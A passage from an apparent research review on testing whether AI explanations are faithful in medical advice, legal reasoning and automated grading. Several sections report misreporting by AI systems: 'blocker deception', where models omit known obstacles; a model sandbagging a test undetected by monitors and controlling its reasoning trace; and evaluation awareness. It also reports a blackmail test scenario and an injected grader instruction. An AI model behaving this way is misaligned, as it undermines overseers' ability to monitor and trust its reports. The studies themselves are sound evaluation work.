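| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 (3.88–4.17) | 3.65 (3.51–3.80) | 3.49 (3.34–3.65) |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 (4.06–4.32) | 3.24 (3.09–3.39) | 2.98 (2.83–3.13) |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 (3.96–4.24) | 4.06 (3.95–4.17) | 4.02 (3.91–4.13) |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 (3.83–4.12) | 3.50 (3.35–3.65) | 3.43 (3.28–3.59) |
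| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 (1.57–1.82) | 2.03 (1.89–2.16) | 2.04 (1.90–2.18) |
| Trustworthiness | Lay readers | 3.98 (3.87–4.09) | 3.91 (3.80–4.02) | 3.83 (3.71–3.94) |
| Ease of understanding | Lay readers | 3.83 (3.71–3.95) | 4.03 (3.92–4.14) | 4.20 (4.10–4.30) |
| Gives clear steps to take | Lay readers | 4.36 (4.26–4.45) | 3.87 (3.76–3.98) | 3.65 (3.53–3.76) |

The physicians thought ChatGPT's replies were clearly more accurate than the others, but the lay readers trusted all three models about equally.

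The researchers also checked whether lay readers trusted the more accurate replies from each model. The correlation between lay trust and the physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Lay trust also correlated with logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but only weakly for Claude (0.11). Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate replies harder to understand (−0.37).

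These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 30 replies. A correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.39. The raters also disagreed among themselves. The reliability of the average rating was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay readers, where 1 is perfect. With ratings this noisy, even two groups whose underlying opinions matched exactly would show a correlation of only about 0.5. The paper's statement that the groups were "generally aligned" is therefore hard to confirm or reject. The lay readers may not be typical patients, since they averaged about 25 years old and half were studying for a degree.

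The experiment measured the quality and plausibility of the models' replies. The paper's abstract describes the physicians as assessing the faithfulness of explanations, but they could not have done so from these replies, because the researchers asked the models for concise advice and did not change the posts to test what the advice depended on.

### What developers report about their own models

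AI developers can read their models' full reasoning traces, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide something, so they are evidence of what it can do, not of how often it does so for a doctor or teacher. Still, a trace with nothing incriminating in it proves less when the model is better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

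OpenAI said its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception".

This matters for explanations because a reader usually assumes that a model has done the work it was asked to do. Suppose a model reviews a patient's record but cannot open the blood results. It recommends a treatment and accurately gives its reasons, all from the doctor's notes. A doctor who read the explanation would assume that the model had also considered the blood results. A hospital could test for this in the same way as for hints, by removing a file from some test records and checking whether the model reports that it is missing.

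Anthropic also looks for influences inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored whether Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

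This is a problem for hint tests too. An exam question followed by "Hint: the correct answer is B" looks artificial, and a model that recognises it as a test might mention the hint more readily than it would mention a similar cue in a real referral letter. More realistic cues would reduce this risk.

### What customers can test without the full trace

A customer can still plant a hint in a question and check the explanation, as Afolabi and colleagues did. This may be the most useful version of the test for a hospital, because doctors read the explanation and not the trace. But customers cannot test whether the trace is faithful.

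Access to models' reasoning traces has narrowed. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return a summary at most.

If a summary mentions the hint, the trace probably did too, but if the summary omits it, the customer cannot tell whether the trace also omitted it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the customer cannot check this for a particular case.

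Customers also cannot edit the trace, which the hint test in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) requires. The researchers inserted a false thought into a model's trace, for instance that it should avoid naming Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups", and then checked whether the model disclosed this reason. By default, recent Claude models return an empty trace field with an encrypted copy of the original. If a customer writes something in the field and sends it back, Anthropic's software ignores the text and restores the original. OpenAI's software drops the earlier reasoning if it detects that a customer has edited the conversation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

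Professional testers also face these limits. *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, describes giving several models a fictional office scenario in which they might resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4's visible reasoning showed that it had recognised the scenario as a test, so the testers made the emails more realistic. They could not report whether two of the other models had recognised the test, because those models' reasoning was hidden.

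## Legal reasoning: whether the verdict depends on the authority cited

Lawyers usually justify a conclusion by citing an authority, such as a statute, a treaty article or an earlier case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They replaced the authority and asked the model again. The models usually named the authority, but their verdicts often stayed the same after the swap. Some of the unchanged verdicts were correct and others could be ordinary mistakes, which weakens the evidence that the models' explanations were unfaithful.

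### How an authority swap works

In the paper's example, prison staff read a detained man's medical letters without his consent. The tester asks a model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The tester then asks whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The model should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times, the cited article may not have influenced the verdict.

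Sadhu and colleagues used four public datasets:

| Dataset | What the model decides | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR (European Court of Human Rights cases) | Whether the facts violate a particular article | Article 8 to Article 3 |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) | Whether the case belongs to a particular issue area | Criminal procedure to economic activity |
| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | Whether the contract contains a particular obligation | Giving notice of compelled disclosure to not soliciting |
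| CaseHOLD (US court decisions) | Which of five holdings, or legal rulings, fits a passage that cites an earlier case | The earlier case's name to "Doe v. Roe" |

The paper acknowledges that an issue area is not really an authority, so the SCOTUS test is closer to sorting cases than to deciding them.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading hosted ones. One of them, Legal-Δ-14B, had extra training in legal reasoning, but the researchers could only reconstruct it approximately because its developers never released the exact model they started from. Each model answered 30 cases per dataset, except the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested only on ECHR and SCOTUS. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and name the authority they relied on before giving a verdict.

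### How often the verdict changed

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. This was easy for the first three datasets, because the question named the authority and the models typically repeated it in their opening sentence. The table shows how often the verdict changed after the swap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD |
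|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% (15–52) | 43% (23–60) | 43% (27–60) | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% (14–48) | 30% (13–47) | 48% (31–66) | 6% (0–17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% (41–76) | 54% (36–71) | 48% (28–68) | 17% (4–33) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% (22–59) | 33% (17–50) | 50% (32–68) | 22% (9–39) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% (20–57) | 60% (40–77) | 43% (27–63) | 8% (0–21) |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33% (17–50) | 70% (53–87) | 43% (27–60) | 8% (0–21) |
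| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% (23–57) | 77% (60–90) | – | – |

With only 30 cases, the intervals are too wide to rank the models. Sadhu and colleagues compared six of them in pairs on ECHR and SCOTUS, and only one of the 30 differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The choice of authorities also affects the results. When the researchers replaced Article 6 (fair trial) with Article 14 (discrimination), Gemma changed its verdict in 63% of cases instead of 37%.

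The paper concludes that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. This is right in that, when a model names the authority every time, readers cannot use the naming to tell whether the verdict depends on it. But the difference between how often a model names the authority and how often its verdict changes does not measure unfaithfulness, because even a model that applied the law perfectly would not change its verdict every time.

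### When the verdict should stay the same

If the guards had also beaten the prisoner, they would probably have violated both articles, and a model would be right to find two violations. If the guards had done nothing wrong, the model should find none.

In the ContractNLI results, the correct answers to the two questions differ for only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would change its answer 40% of the time. The six models tested changed theirs 43% to 50% of the time, which is no evidence that they ignored the obligation in the question.

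Sadhu and colleagues also report results for cases in which the correct answers do differ. They drew 30 such cases for each of ECHR and SCOTUS, and used the 12 contracts for ContractNLI. A perfect model would change its verdict in all of them, but one that makes mistakes would not. Getting one question right and the other wrong produces the same verdict twice, so the verdict changes only if the model gets both right or both wrong. For a model with accuracy a on each question, whose mistakes are independent:

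expected rate of change = a² + (1 − a)²

A model that is right 80% of the time would change its verdict in only 68% of cases, even if it considered the authority every time. The table compares the published rates with the rates this formula predicts from each model's accuracy on the original samples.

| Model | ECHR: actual | ECHR: expected | SCOTUS: actual | SCOTUS: expected | ContractNLI: actual | ContractNLI: expected |
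|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 80% | 33% | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 72% | 37% | 61% | 67% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 57% | 52% | 87% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 50% | 47% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 56% | 67% | 72% | 67% | 64% |

Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the results on ContractNLI. Some answers counted as mistakes may be defensible, because the dataset's labels are open to dispute. *Know Your Limits* reports a relabelling of part of the dataset, which found that many legally sound inferences strictly follow from the contract only with unstated assumptions.

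On ECHR and SCOTUS, all ten rates are lower than expected, some of them much lower. The models seem to give the same answer to both questions more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. One likely reason is that the facts determine the verdict, so a model that reads about a mistreated prisoner finds a violation whichever article is cited. In that case, an explanation that presented the article as decisive would be unfaithful.

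There are other possible reasons, though. The new cases may be harder than the original ones, or the models may be less accurate on the second question. A model might also apply Article 3 but set the threshold too low, counting the reading of someone's medical letters as degrading treatment. Its explanation would then be faithful but legally wrong, and an authority swap cannot distinguish this error from ignoring the article.

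### Rewording the question

Some verdicts would change after any edit, as some answers to medical questions did. Sadhu and colleagues checked this on ECHR by rewording the question without changing the article or the facts. The five models changed 14% to 23% of their verdicts, compared with 31% to 59% when the article changed. The difference is 17 to 35 percentage points, so the article probably influences the verdict.

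In another control, the researchers replaced the second authority with a placeholder that has no legal standing. The verdict changed in 10% to 52% of ECHR cases. For both Qwen models, the placeholder changed more verdicts than Article 3 did, which the researchers take as a sign that part of the effect may come simply from changing the prompt.

The placeholder can change which verdict is sensible. Nobody can violate an article that does not exist, so the model should always answer "no violation". Half of the original cases involved a violation of Article 8, so a perfect model would change its verdict 50% of the time. Qwen3-14B's rate of 52% is therefore close to ideal. Gemma's 10% is more worrying, because it suggests that the model often found a violation of a made-up article.

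### Changing a precedent's name but not its content

The CaseHOLD test keeps the question and all five options the same, and replaces only the name of the earlier case. The software found a name to replace in 24 of the 30 passages. Qwen3-8B gave a usable pair of answers for 18 of these and never changed its choice. The paper gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the rate of changed answers, but only because its method resamples the observed cases, none of which included a change. A more suitable method gives an upper limit of about 18%.

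These low rates do not show that the models ignored the precedent, because the passage still describes the legal point at issue. A lawyer would probably choose the same holding whatever the case was called. Sadhu and colleagues make the same point and treat this result as weaker evidence than the others.

Changing what the law provides is a better way to test whether a model applies the law it cites. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on environmental law enforcement, includes pairs of questions with the same facts but different versions of the legal provision. GPT-5.5 writes the altered version, which may change the fine or the conditions for a penalty, and the dataset gives the expected conclusion for both versions. *LawShift* covers 31 types of change to statutes and reports that five leading models for predicting judgments had significant difficulty responding to them.

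This design can reveal when a model cites a law accurately but applies a different one. Suppose a statute used to set a maximum fine of €10,000, and the version in the prompt raises it to €50,000. A model might quote the new version but propose a fine based on the old one, which it learned in training. A tester who only replaced the statute's name would miss this.

### Reading the verdict as the text unfolds

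Sadhu and colleagues also used a white-box test to estimate when each model settled on its verdict. As a model writes, it converts some of its activations, called the hidden state, into a probability for every possible next word. The researchers calculated these probabilities at the end of each sentence of the reasoning, and looked only at the words that could express a verdict. If the leading option scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next one, they recorded the model as leaning towards it. Otherwise, they recorded no clear verdict. For example, a model that gave "YES" a probability of 6% and "NO" 2% was recorded as leaning towards yes.

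The commitment point is the earliest sentence after which the reading no longer changes. If the readings after each of six sentences are unclear, no, yes, yes, yes and yes, the commitment point is the third sentence.

The ECHR cases needed a rougher method, because models write "VIOLATION" in several pieces instead of as one word. The researchers took the 200 most likely next pieces and counted how many suggested each verdict. About 80% of the matches pointed to "no violation" regardless of the case, so they corrected for this. Removing the correction moved Qwen3-8B's commitment point in 8 of 30 cases, so a reading for a single case is not very reliable.

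The test found no model that committed to a verdict before naming the authority. However, the models usually named the authority in their first sentence, and the test first checked for a verdict at the end of that sentence. It was therefore very unlikely to detect an earlier commitment, and the paper acknowledges that the test may have missed one.

The researchers also counted how often each model named the authority again after committing. On SCOTUS, Qwen3-14B did so in every case but changed its verdict least often after a swap (30%). Legal-Δ-14B never did so, yet changed its verdict in 70% of cases. Repeated references to an authority are therefore not a reliable sign that the verdict depends on it.

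### Checking three-part arguments against their sources

Lawyers also use models to draft arguments, which do not contain a verdict to test. Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, built a pipeline that checks such arguments in US trade secret disputes. Each argument has three parts:

1. The plaintiff cites an earlier case that the plaintiff won and points out what it has in common with the current one.
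2. The defendant explains how that case differs and cites one that the defendant won.
3. The plaintiff explains how the defendant's case differs.

The pipeline represents each case as a list of legal factors, chosen from a standard set of 26. For example, it is a factor for the plaintiff that the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement, and a factor for the defendant that people could learn the information by taking the product apart. The model under test receives the lists for the current case and two precedents, and writes the argument. GPT-4.1 then extracts the factors that the argument attributes to each case, and software compares them with the original lists.

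There are three scores:

accuracy = 1 − (factors attributed to the wrong case or invented ÷ all factors in the three cases)

use of factors = factors correctly attributed ÷ all factors in the three cases

abstention = correct refusals ÷ sets of cases that support no argument

For example, if the three cases have 36 factors, and an argument attributes 20 correctly and 2 incorrectly, its accuracy is 94% and its use of factors is 56%. For the abstention score, the researchers made 30 sets of cases in which the current case shared no factors with either precedent. They told the models to write a fixed phrase and stop if they found no shared factors.

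The table shows the results for eight models, all now old. The first two scores come from 30 ordinary sets of cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Use of factors | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 91.4% | 72.6% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 57% |
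| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0% |

The accuracy score favours models that cite fewer factors, because it divides the errors by the number of factors in the cases instead of the number in the argument. GPT-4o-mini scores slightly higher than Llama 3 70B, even though roughly 7% of the factors it cited were wrong, compared with roughly 4% for Llama. The scores also depend on GPT-4.1 reading the arguments correctly, and Zhang and colleagues report only that spot checks showed high accuracy.

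Omissions were much more common than inventions. In one case, Llama 3 8B, arguing for the plaintiff, did not mention that a former employee had brought development materials to the defendant, although this was true of both the current case and the precedent. A human advocate may deliberately leave out a weak point, so the ideal score is not necessarily 100%, but this fact helped the plaintiff.

Three models never abstained. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning trace that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed that the current case and a precedent shared two. A lawyer who read only the trace might assume that the model had compared the cases properly.

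### Why correct use of the sources is not enough

This pipeline adds a useful check for omissions but, like a grounding score, cannot show why the model chose its argument. A model that cited a precedent only because the plaintiff won that case would get a perfect score if it correctly listed everything the two cases have in common.

The abstention test comes closest to revealing this. The models' stated reason for citing a precedent is that it shares factors with the current case, yet most of them usually cited one even when no factors were shared. However, they may have done so because the prompt asked for a three-part argument. A more direct test would remove the shared factors from a case in which the model cited a precedent and check whether the model still cited it.

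Law firms that use a model for drafting may most need a check on its sources. A lawyer's argument for a client has to describe the cases accurately, but it doesn't have to reveal what convinced the lawyer. Faithfulness matters more when a model recommends a verdict or advises a client on their chances.

Reading a model's activations does not yet solve the problem either. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect the same 26 factors from the activations of three small open models. The classifiers were almost perfect on short passages that another model had written for the test, but so was a classifier that used only the passages' words and word pairs. The result shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but does not establish that the model's output depends on it. Zhang and Ashley propose testing this by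 suppressing or amplifying parts of the activations, but leave it for future work.

### Facts edited by legal experts

An authority swap is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the verdict should change. One remedy is to have people with legal training make the edits. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JPO* to evaluate a method for training models to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The models write out the relevant facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence, in that order.

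Collaborators with legal backgrounds edited 500 cases, changing one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. A model passed if the article it cited, the charge or the sentence changed in the direction expected under the law. Qwen2.5-7B passed on 43% of the cases before training, 61% after learning from worked examples, and 83% after the full training. With 500 cases, each figure is accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

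The experts choose facts that ought to change the outcome, so an unchanged answer is much more likely to be a real failure than it is with automatic deletion. They also know which way the outcome should change, which automatic deletion does not establish. If a model gives a shorter sentence after the quantity of drugs increases, a test that counts any change would pass the model, but the experts' test would not.

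Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, argue that a legal test also needs edits that should make no difference. They separate changes that can alter the verdict, such as replacing intent with negligence, from changes that should not, such as altering a defendant's gender or wealth. Using both kinds would catch a model that responds to every edit as well as one that responds to none.

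The JPO test includes only edits that should matter, and Kang and colleagues do not report how often a model's answer changes when an unedited case is run again. Prison sentences may vary from one run to the next, and a prison sentence that changed at random every time would move in the expected direction about half the time. Much of the untrained model's 43% could therefore be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the 83%.

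Kang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but it is better evidence that the facts do. A model could predict a sentence directly from the quantity of drugs, without using its analysis of the statute, and still pass.

Another of their experiments shows that how the training explanations are written can matter. A larger model that could see the real judgment wrote them. When the researchers let this larger model start from the judgment and justify it backwards, the model trained on its explanations passed only 60% of the edited cases, compared with 83% when the larger model had to reason forwards from the facts. The trained model's score for predicting sentences fell much less, from 0.551 to 0.522. A developer who checked only that score would have seen little difference between two models that responded very differently to decisive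 facts.

A law firm could run a similar test on a hosted model. With 50 edited cases, a pass rate of 83% would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. To test the explanations too, the firm would have to check whether the model had cited each decisive fact before the lawyers changed it. If doubling the quantity of drugs reliably lengthens the sentence, but the original explanation mentions only the defendant's criminal record, the explanation has left out a fact that affected the sentence.

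## Education: whether the stated reasons explain the score

Automated graders can give reasons for their scores. In a test on ratings of mathematics lessons, a statistical method seemed to identify the sentences behind a score more reliably than language models did, but the comparison was uneven because the two methods explained different models. Other research has tested whether graders' explanations resemble a human rater's reasons or help students improve, not whether they explain the score. Nobody appears to have published a faithfulness test of a tutoring system in use.

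### Two ways to explain a lesson's score

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,005 transcript segments, each covering up to 15 minutes of an elementary school mathematics lesson. An expert rated each segment from 1 to 7 for how well the teacher's feedback extended the pupils' understanding.

The researchers compared two groups of models. They trained eight small language models of an older type, such as BERT, on 4,775 of the segments to output a score. They prompted nine larger open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, to score segments using seven examples included in the prompt. They tested the models on the remaining 1,230 segments.

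For the small models, the explanation was a Shapley value for each sentence. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Suppose a segment has only two sentences, "Why did you choose 12?" (A) and "How could you check that?" (B), and a model gives these scores:

| Sentences included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 |
| Only A | 4.0 |
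| Only B | 3.8 |
| Both | 4.2 |

If A comes first, it adds 1.0 and B then adds 0.2. If B comes first, it adds 0.8 and A then adds 0.4. The Shapley value is a sentence's average contribution over all the possible orders:

Shapley value of A = (1.0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7

Shapley value of B = (0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The values add up to 1.2, the full difference between 3.0 and 4.2. Deleting one sentence at a time would credit A with only 0.4 and B with 0.2, because each question partly makes up for the loss of the other. Shapley values therefore reduce the problem of redundant facts that affected the tests on medical exam questions. However, in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) point out a drawback. Because the values always add up exactly, they divide any joint effect among the individual items and never show part of a score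 as unexplained.

Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation. Ten sentences have 1,024 possible combinations, and the number doubles with each extra sentence, so for long texts software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

For the larger models, the researchers numbered the sentences and asked the model to explain the score by listing the ten that had most influenced it, in order of importance.

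### Deleting the chosen sentences

Bueno and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation by deleting sentences. They removed the top sentence, had the same model score the segment again, and repeated this with each next sentence until all ten were gone. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length as a control.

The table shows the average change in score after ten deletions. A positive number means the score fell. The last column shows how much each model's scores vary between segments, measured by standard deviation.

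| Model | Explanation | Chosen sentences | Random sentences | Difference | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Shapley | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.247 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | Shapley | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.144 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | Shapley | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.113 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | Own list | 0.388 | −0.036 | 0.424 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own list | 0.174 | −0.076 | 0.250 | 1.60 |
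| Mistral Small | Own list | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.77 |

The raw score changes do not support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that Shapley values are substantially more faithful than the models' own lists. Averaged over all 17 models, ten deletions lowered the score by 0.18 points when based on Shapley values and by 0.17 when based on the lists. In the table, the drop after subtracting the effect of random deletions is larger for the lists (0.23 points) than for Shapley values (0.17).

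The spread of the scores provides better support. The small models score nearly every segment close to 4, so a change of 0.2 is large for them. On average, scores changed by 0.60 of each model's own standard deviation with Shapley values and by 0.17 with lists.

The order of the sentences also favours Shapley values. With BERT large, the first deletion lowered the score by 0.080 and the tenth by 0.014, as it should if the most influential sentence comes first. With Qwen3 235B, the first lowered it by 0.031 and the tenth by 0.141. (Some of that last drop may come from 17 very short segments that ran out of sentences.)

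### How little the explanations agree

A model's list and the Shapley ranking typically shared only one or two of their ten sentences. Two random lists of ten from a 100-sentence transcript would share one on average. The two methods' rankings were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06.

Bueno and colleagues print randomly selected examples. Sentences that only the larger models chose include "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", which is recognisably feedback. Sentences that only the Shapley values identified include "635." and "1, 2, 3." A teacher would find the first kind much more plausible as an explanation, but the numbers may in fact have influenced the small models' output.

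Teachers spoke 74% of the sentences chosen using Shapley values and 80% of those chosen using lists. Bueno and colleagues consider this consistent with a rating of the teacher's feedback, but both figures are not far above the 70% that random selection would give, since teachers spoke 70% of the sentences in the test segments.

The researchers also tried each explanation on the other group of models. Deleting the sentences the larger models listed changed the small models' scores much less than deleting the sentences with high Shapley values. This is unsurprising, because the Shapley values came from the small models.

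The reverse test is more informative. Deleting the sentence with the highest Shapley value for a small model often changed a larger model's score a lot, and further deletions had little effect. So Shapley values calculated for one model sometimes identified a sentence that mattered to another. Deleting a random sentence from the same segments would show how much of that first change comes from removing any sentence.

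### Why the comparison is uneven

All the Shapley values explained small trained models, while all the lists came from large prompted ones. If the small models' scores depend heavily on a few sentences and the large models' scores depend on the text as a whole, deletions will change the small models' scores more, even if both explanations are equally good. A fairer test would calculate Shapley values for a large model's scores and compare them with that model's own list. This would take many more queries, but a tester could use short segments to limit the number.

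The scoring also differed, because the small models output decimals while the large ones had to give a whole number. Suppose a large model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 3. If deleting a sentence changes these to 55% and 45%, the model still answers 4, so the score doesn't show the effect. Across 1,230 segments, some scores will be close enough to a boundary to change, so the average should capture part of the effect. But if a model is nearly certain of most of its scores, small effects will rarely change them.

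The prompt may have put the lists at a further disadvantage. It attributed the score to an expert, although a model had predicted it. It also instructed the model to focus on aspects relevant to the quality of feedback, such as questioning and encouragement. A model that followed these instructions would list sentences that could justify an expert's rating, even if it could identify something else that had influenced its own.

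A low rating may also depend on something that is missing. If a teacher never asks pupils to explain their answers, that is a good reason for a 2, but a tester has no sentence to delete. The prompt mentioned the absence of good features, but the model could respond only with sentence numbers. A tester could check such a reason by adding a question that asks pupils to explain an answer and seeing whether the score rises.

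Finally, rises and falls in the score can cancel out in the average change. A dismissive reply may lower a score, so deleting it should raise the score. An explanation that correctly identifies five sentences that helped and five that hurt could therefore look worthless. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, would be a better measure, as long as the tester also calculated it for random deletions.

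Shapley values may still be the better method, but this experiment cannot show whether the difference came from the method or the model. Even with Shapley values, these scores would not be worth using, because the best small model was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every segment the same score, and the best large model was off by 1.02. A faithful explanation could still be useful if it revealed that the model was responding to "635."

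### Whether a scorer treats grammar and vocabulary separately

Essay graders often explain a score by criterion, for example by saying the grammar was weak but the vocabulary was good. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested whether such criteria have separate effects inside a model. The study used 25 open-weight models with up to about 10 billion parameters, and written answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test has six criteria, though not every task uses all of them.

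The experiment had three main steps:

1. Another model rewrote 26 high-scoring answers to make them worse on one criterion at a time, producing 104 flawed versions. Two trained graders correctly identified the intended flaw in every one.
2. The researchers compared each scoring model's activations for the original and flawed versions. The average difference gave them a "direction" for each criterion, such as the change in activations that goes with better grammar.
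3. They added a direction to the activations while the model scored a flawed answer, and measured how much the score changed. They calculated the score from the probabilities of all the possible digits, so they could detect changes too small to alter a whole number.

If a model handles grammar separately from vocabulary, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points. But on average, it raised the score only 0.007 points more than a mismatched direction did, a difference of less than 2% of its effect. Adding the direction for the sixth criterion, the relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect.

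The models therefore seem to use something closer to one general measure of quality than a separate measure for each criterion. If so, an explanation that attributes a lost mark to grammar may be more specific than the process that produced the score.

This result may not apply to commercial graders. Huang and colleagues used base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and most of these models agreed poorly with human raters. The seven that agreed best showed the same pattern, though. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of answers, so some were imprecise. With the most reliable directions, the advantage of a match rose to about 8% of its effect, which is still small. Human raters may also let an overall impression affect their scores on every criterion, so a model with one general control could have learned this from people.

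A black-box tester could worsen either an essay's grammar or its vocabulary and see the score fall each time. That would show that both matter, but not whether the model handles them separately. A tester with internal access can check this directly by changing the activations as well as reading them. Huang and colleagues could predict the human scores well from the activations for the longest task. Most of the criteria had partly distinct directions in the activations for the two longer tasks, but the criteria did not control the score independently.

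Another option is to design the grader so that its reasons are known. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into parts and lets each score from a language model affect only one of them. The company can then calculate how much each part contributed to the final result, but it may still not know why the model gave a part a low score.

### Reasons that resemble a human rater's

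Some researchers instead judge a model's reasons by comparing them with a person's. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models, all now old, grade 30 emails that US college students wrote in Chinese. Software then measured how similar in meaning each model's reasons were to one human rater's.

Hua and colleagues report that the reasons were more similar when the model and the rater gave the same score, but their tables mostly show the opposite. For six of the seven models, the average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, although one of those averages comes from a single email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point.

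With so few emails, neither pattern is reliable. Even a strong pattern would be evidence that the model's reasons were plausible, not that they were faithful.

### Feedback that helps a student improve

In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) assess essay feedback by its value for teaching. They trained three small models to judge whether feedback refers to specific parts of the essay, suggests useful revisions and fits the rubric's description of the score. The models agreed with education experts on which of two pieces of feedback was better 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the quality being judged.

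The selected feedback also seems useful. A small language model, standing in for a student, revised essays using either high-rated or low-rated feedback. Experts preferred the revisions based on high-rated feedback 70% of the time. Real students might respond differently.

None of this shows why an essay got its score. In the main experiments, people scored the essays first. GPT-5.1 then wrote the feedback after seeing the scores, but it had no access to the raters' thoughts. The feedback could still be excellent advice, but it could not have influenced the scores.

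Chu and colleagues also trained models to produce both scores and feedback. These models scored more accurately when they gave the score first. Developers who want accurate scores therefore have a reason to put the explanation after the score, where it can't affect the scoring.

A teacher may take marks off an essay for its many spelling mistakes but write "try to answer the opposing argument" because that advice would help the student more. The comment is good teaching even though it doesn't explain the mark.

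### When a student needs the real reason

A student who wants to write better mainly needs good advice. But students need to know what lowered their grade if they want to contest it, which some have a legal right to do, or to find out whether the grader penalised a dialect or an unusual but valid method.

Sometimes the reason for a score has nothing to do with the student's work. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on two computer science exams. Adding a short instruction to act as a strict grader disrupted grading in 14 of them, with an average error of at least 8 points, and three stopped grading altogether. A student marked down this way might receive a list of real mistakes in their answers, but the list would not mention the instruction. The school could find the cause by grading the same answers with and without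 the instruction. Additional training on about 3,900 graded examples nearly eliminated the problem in five small models.

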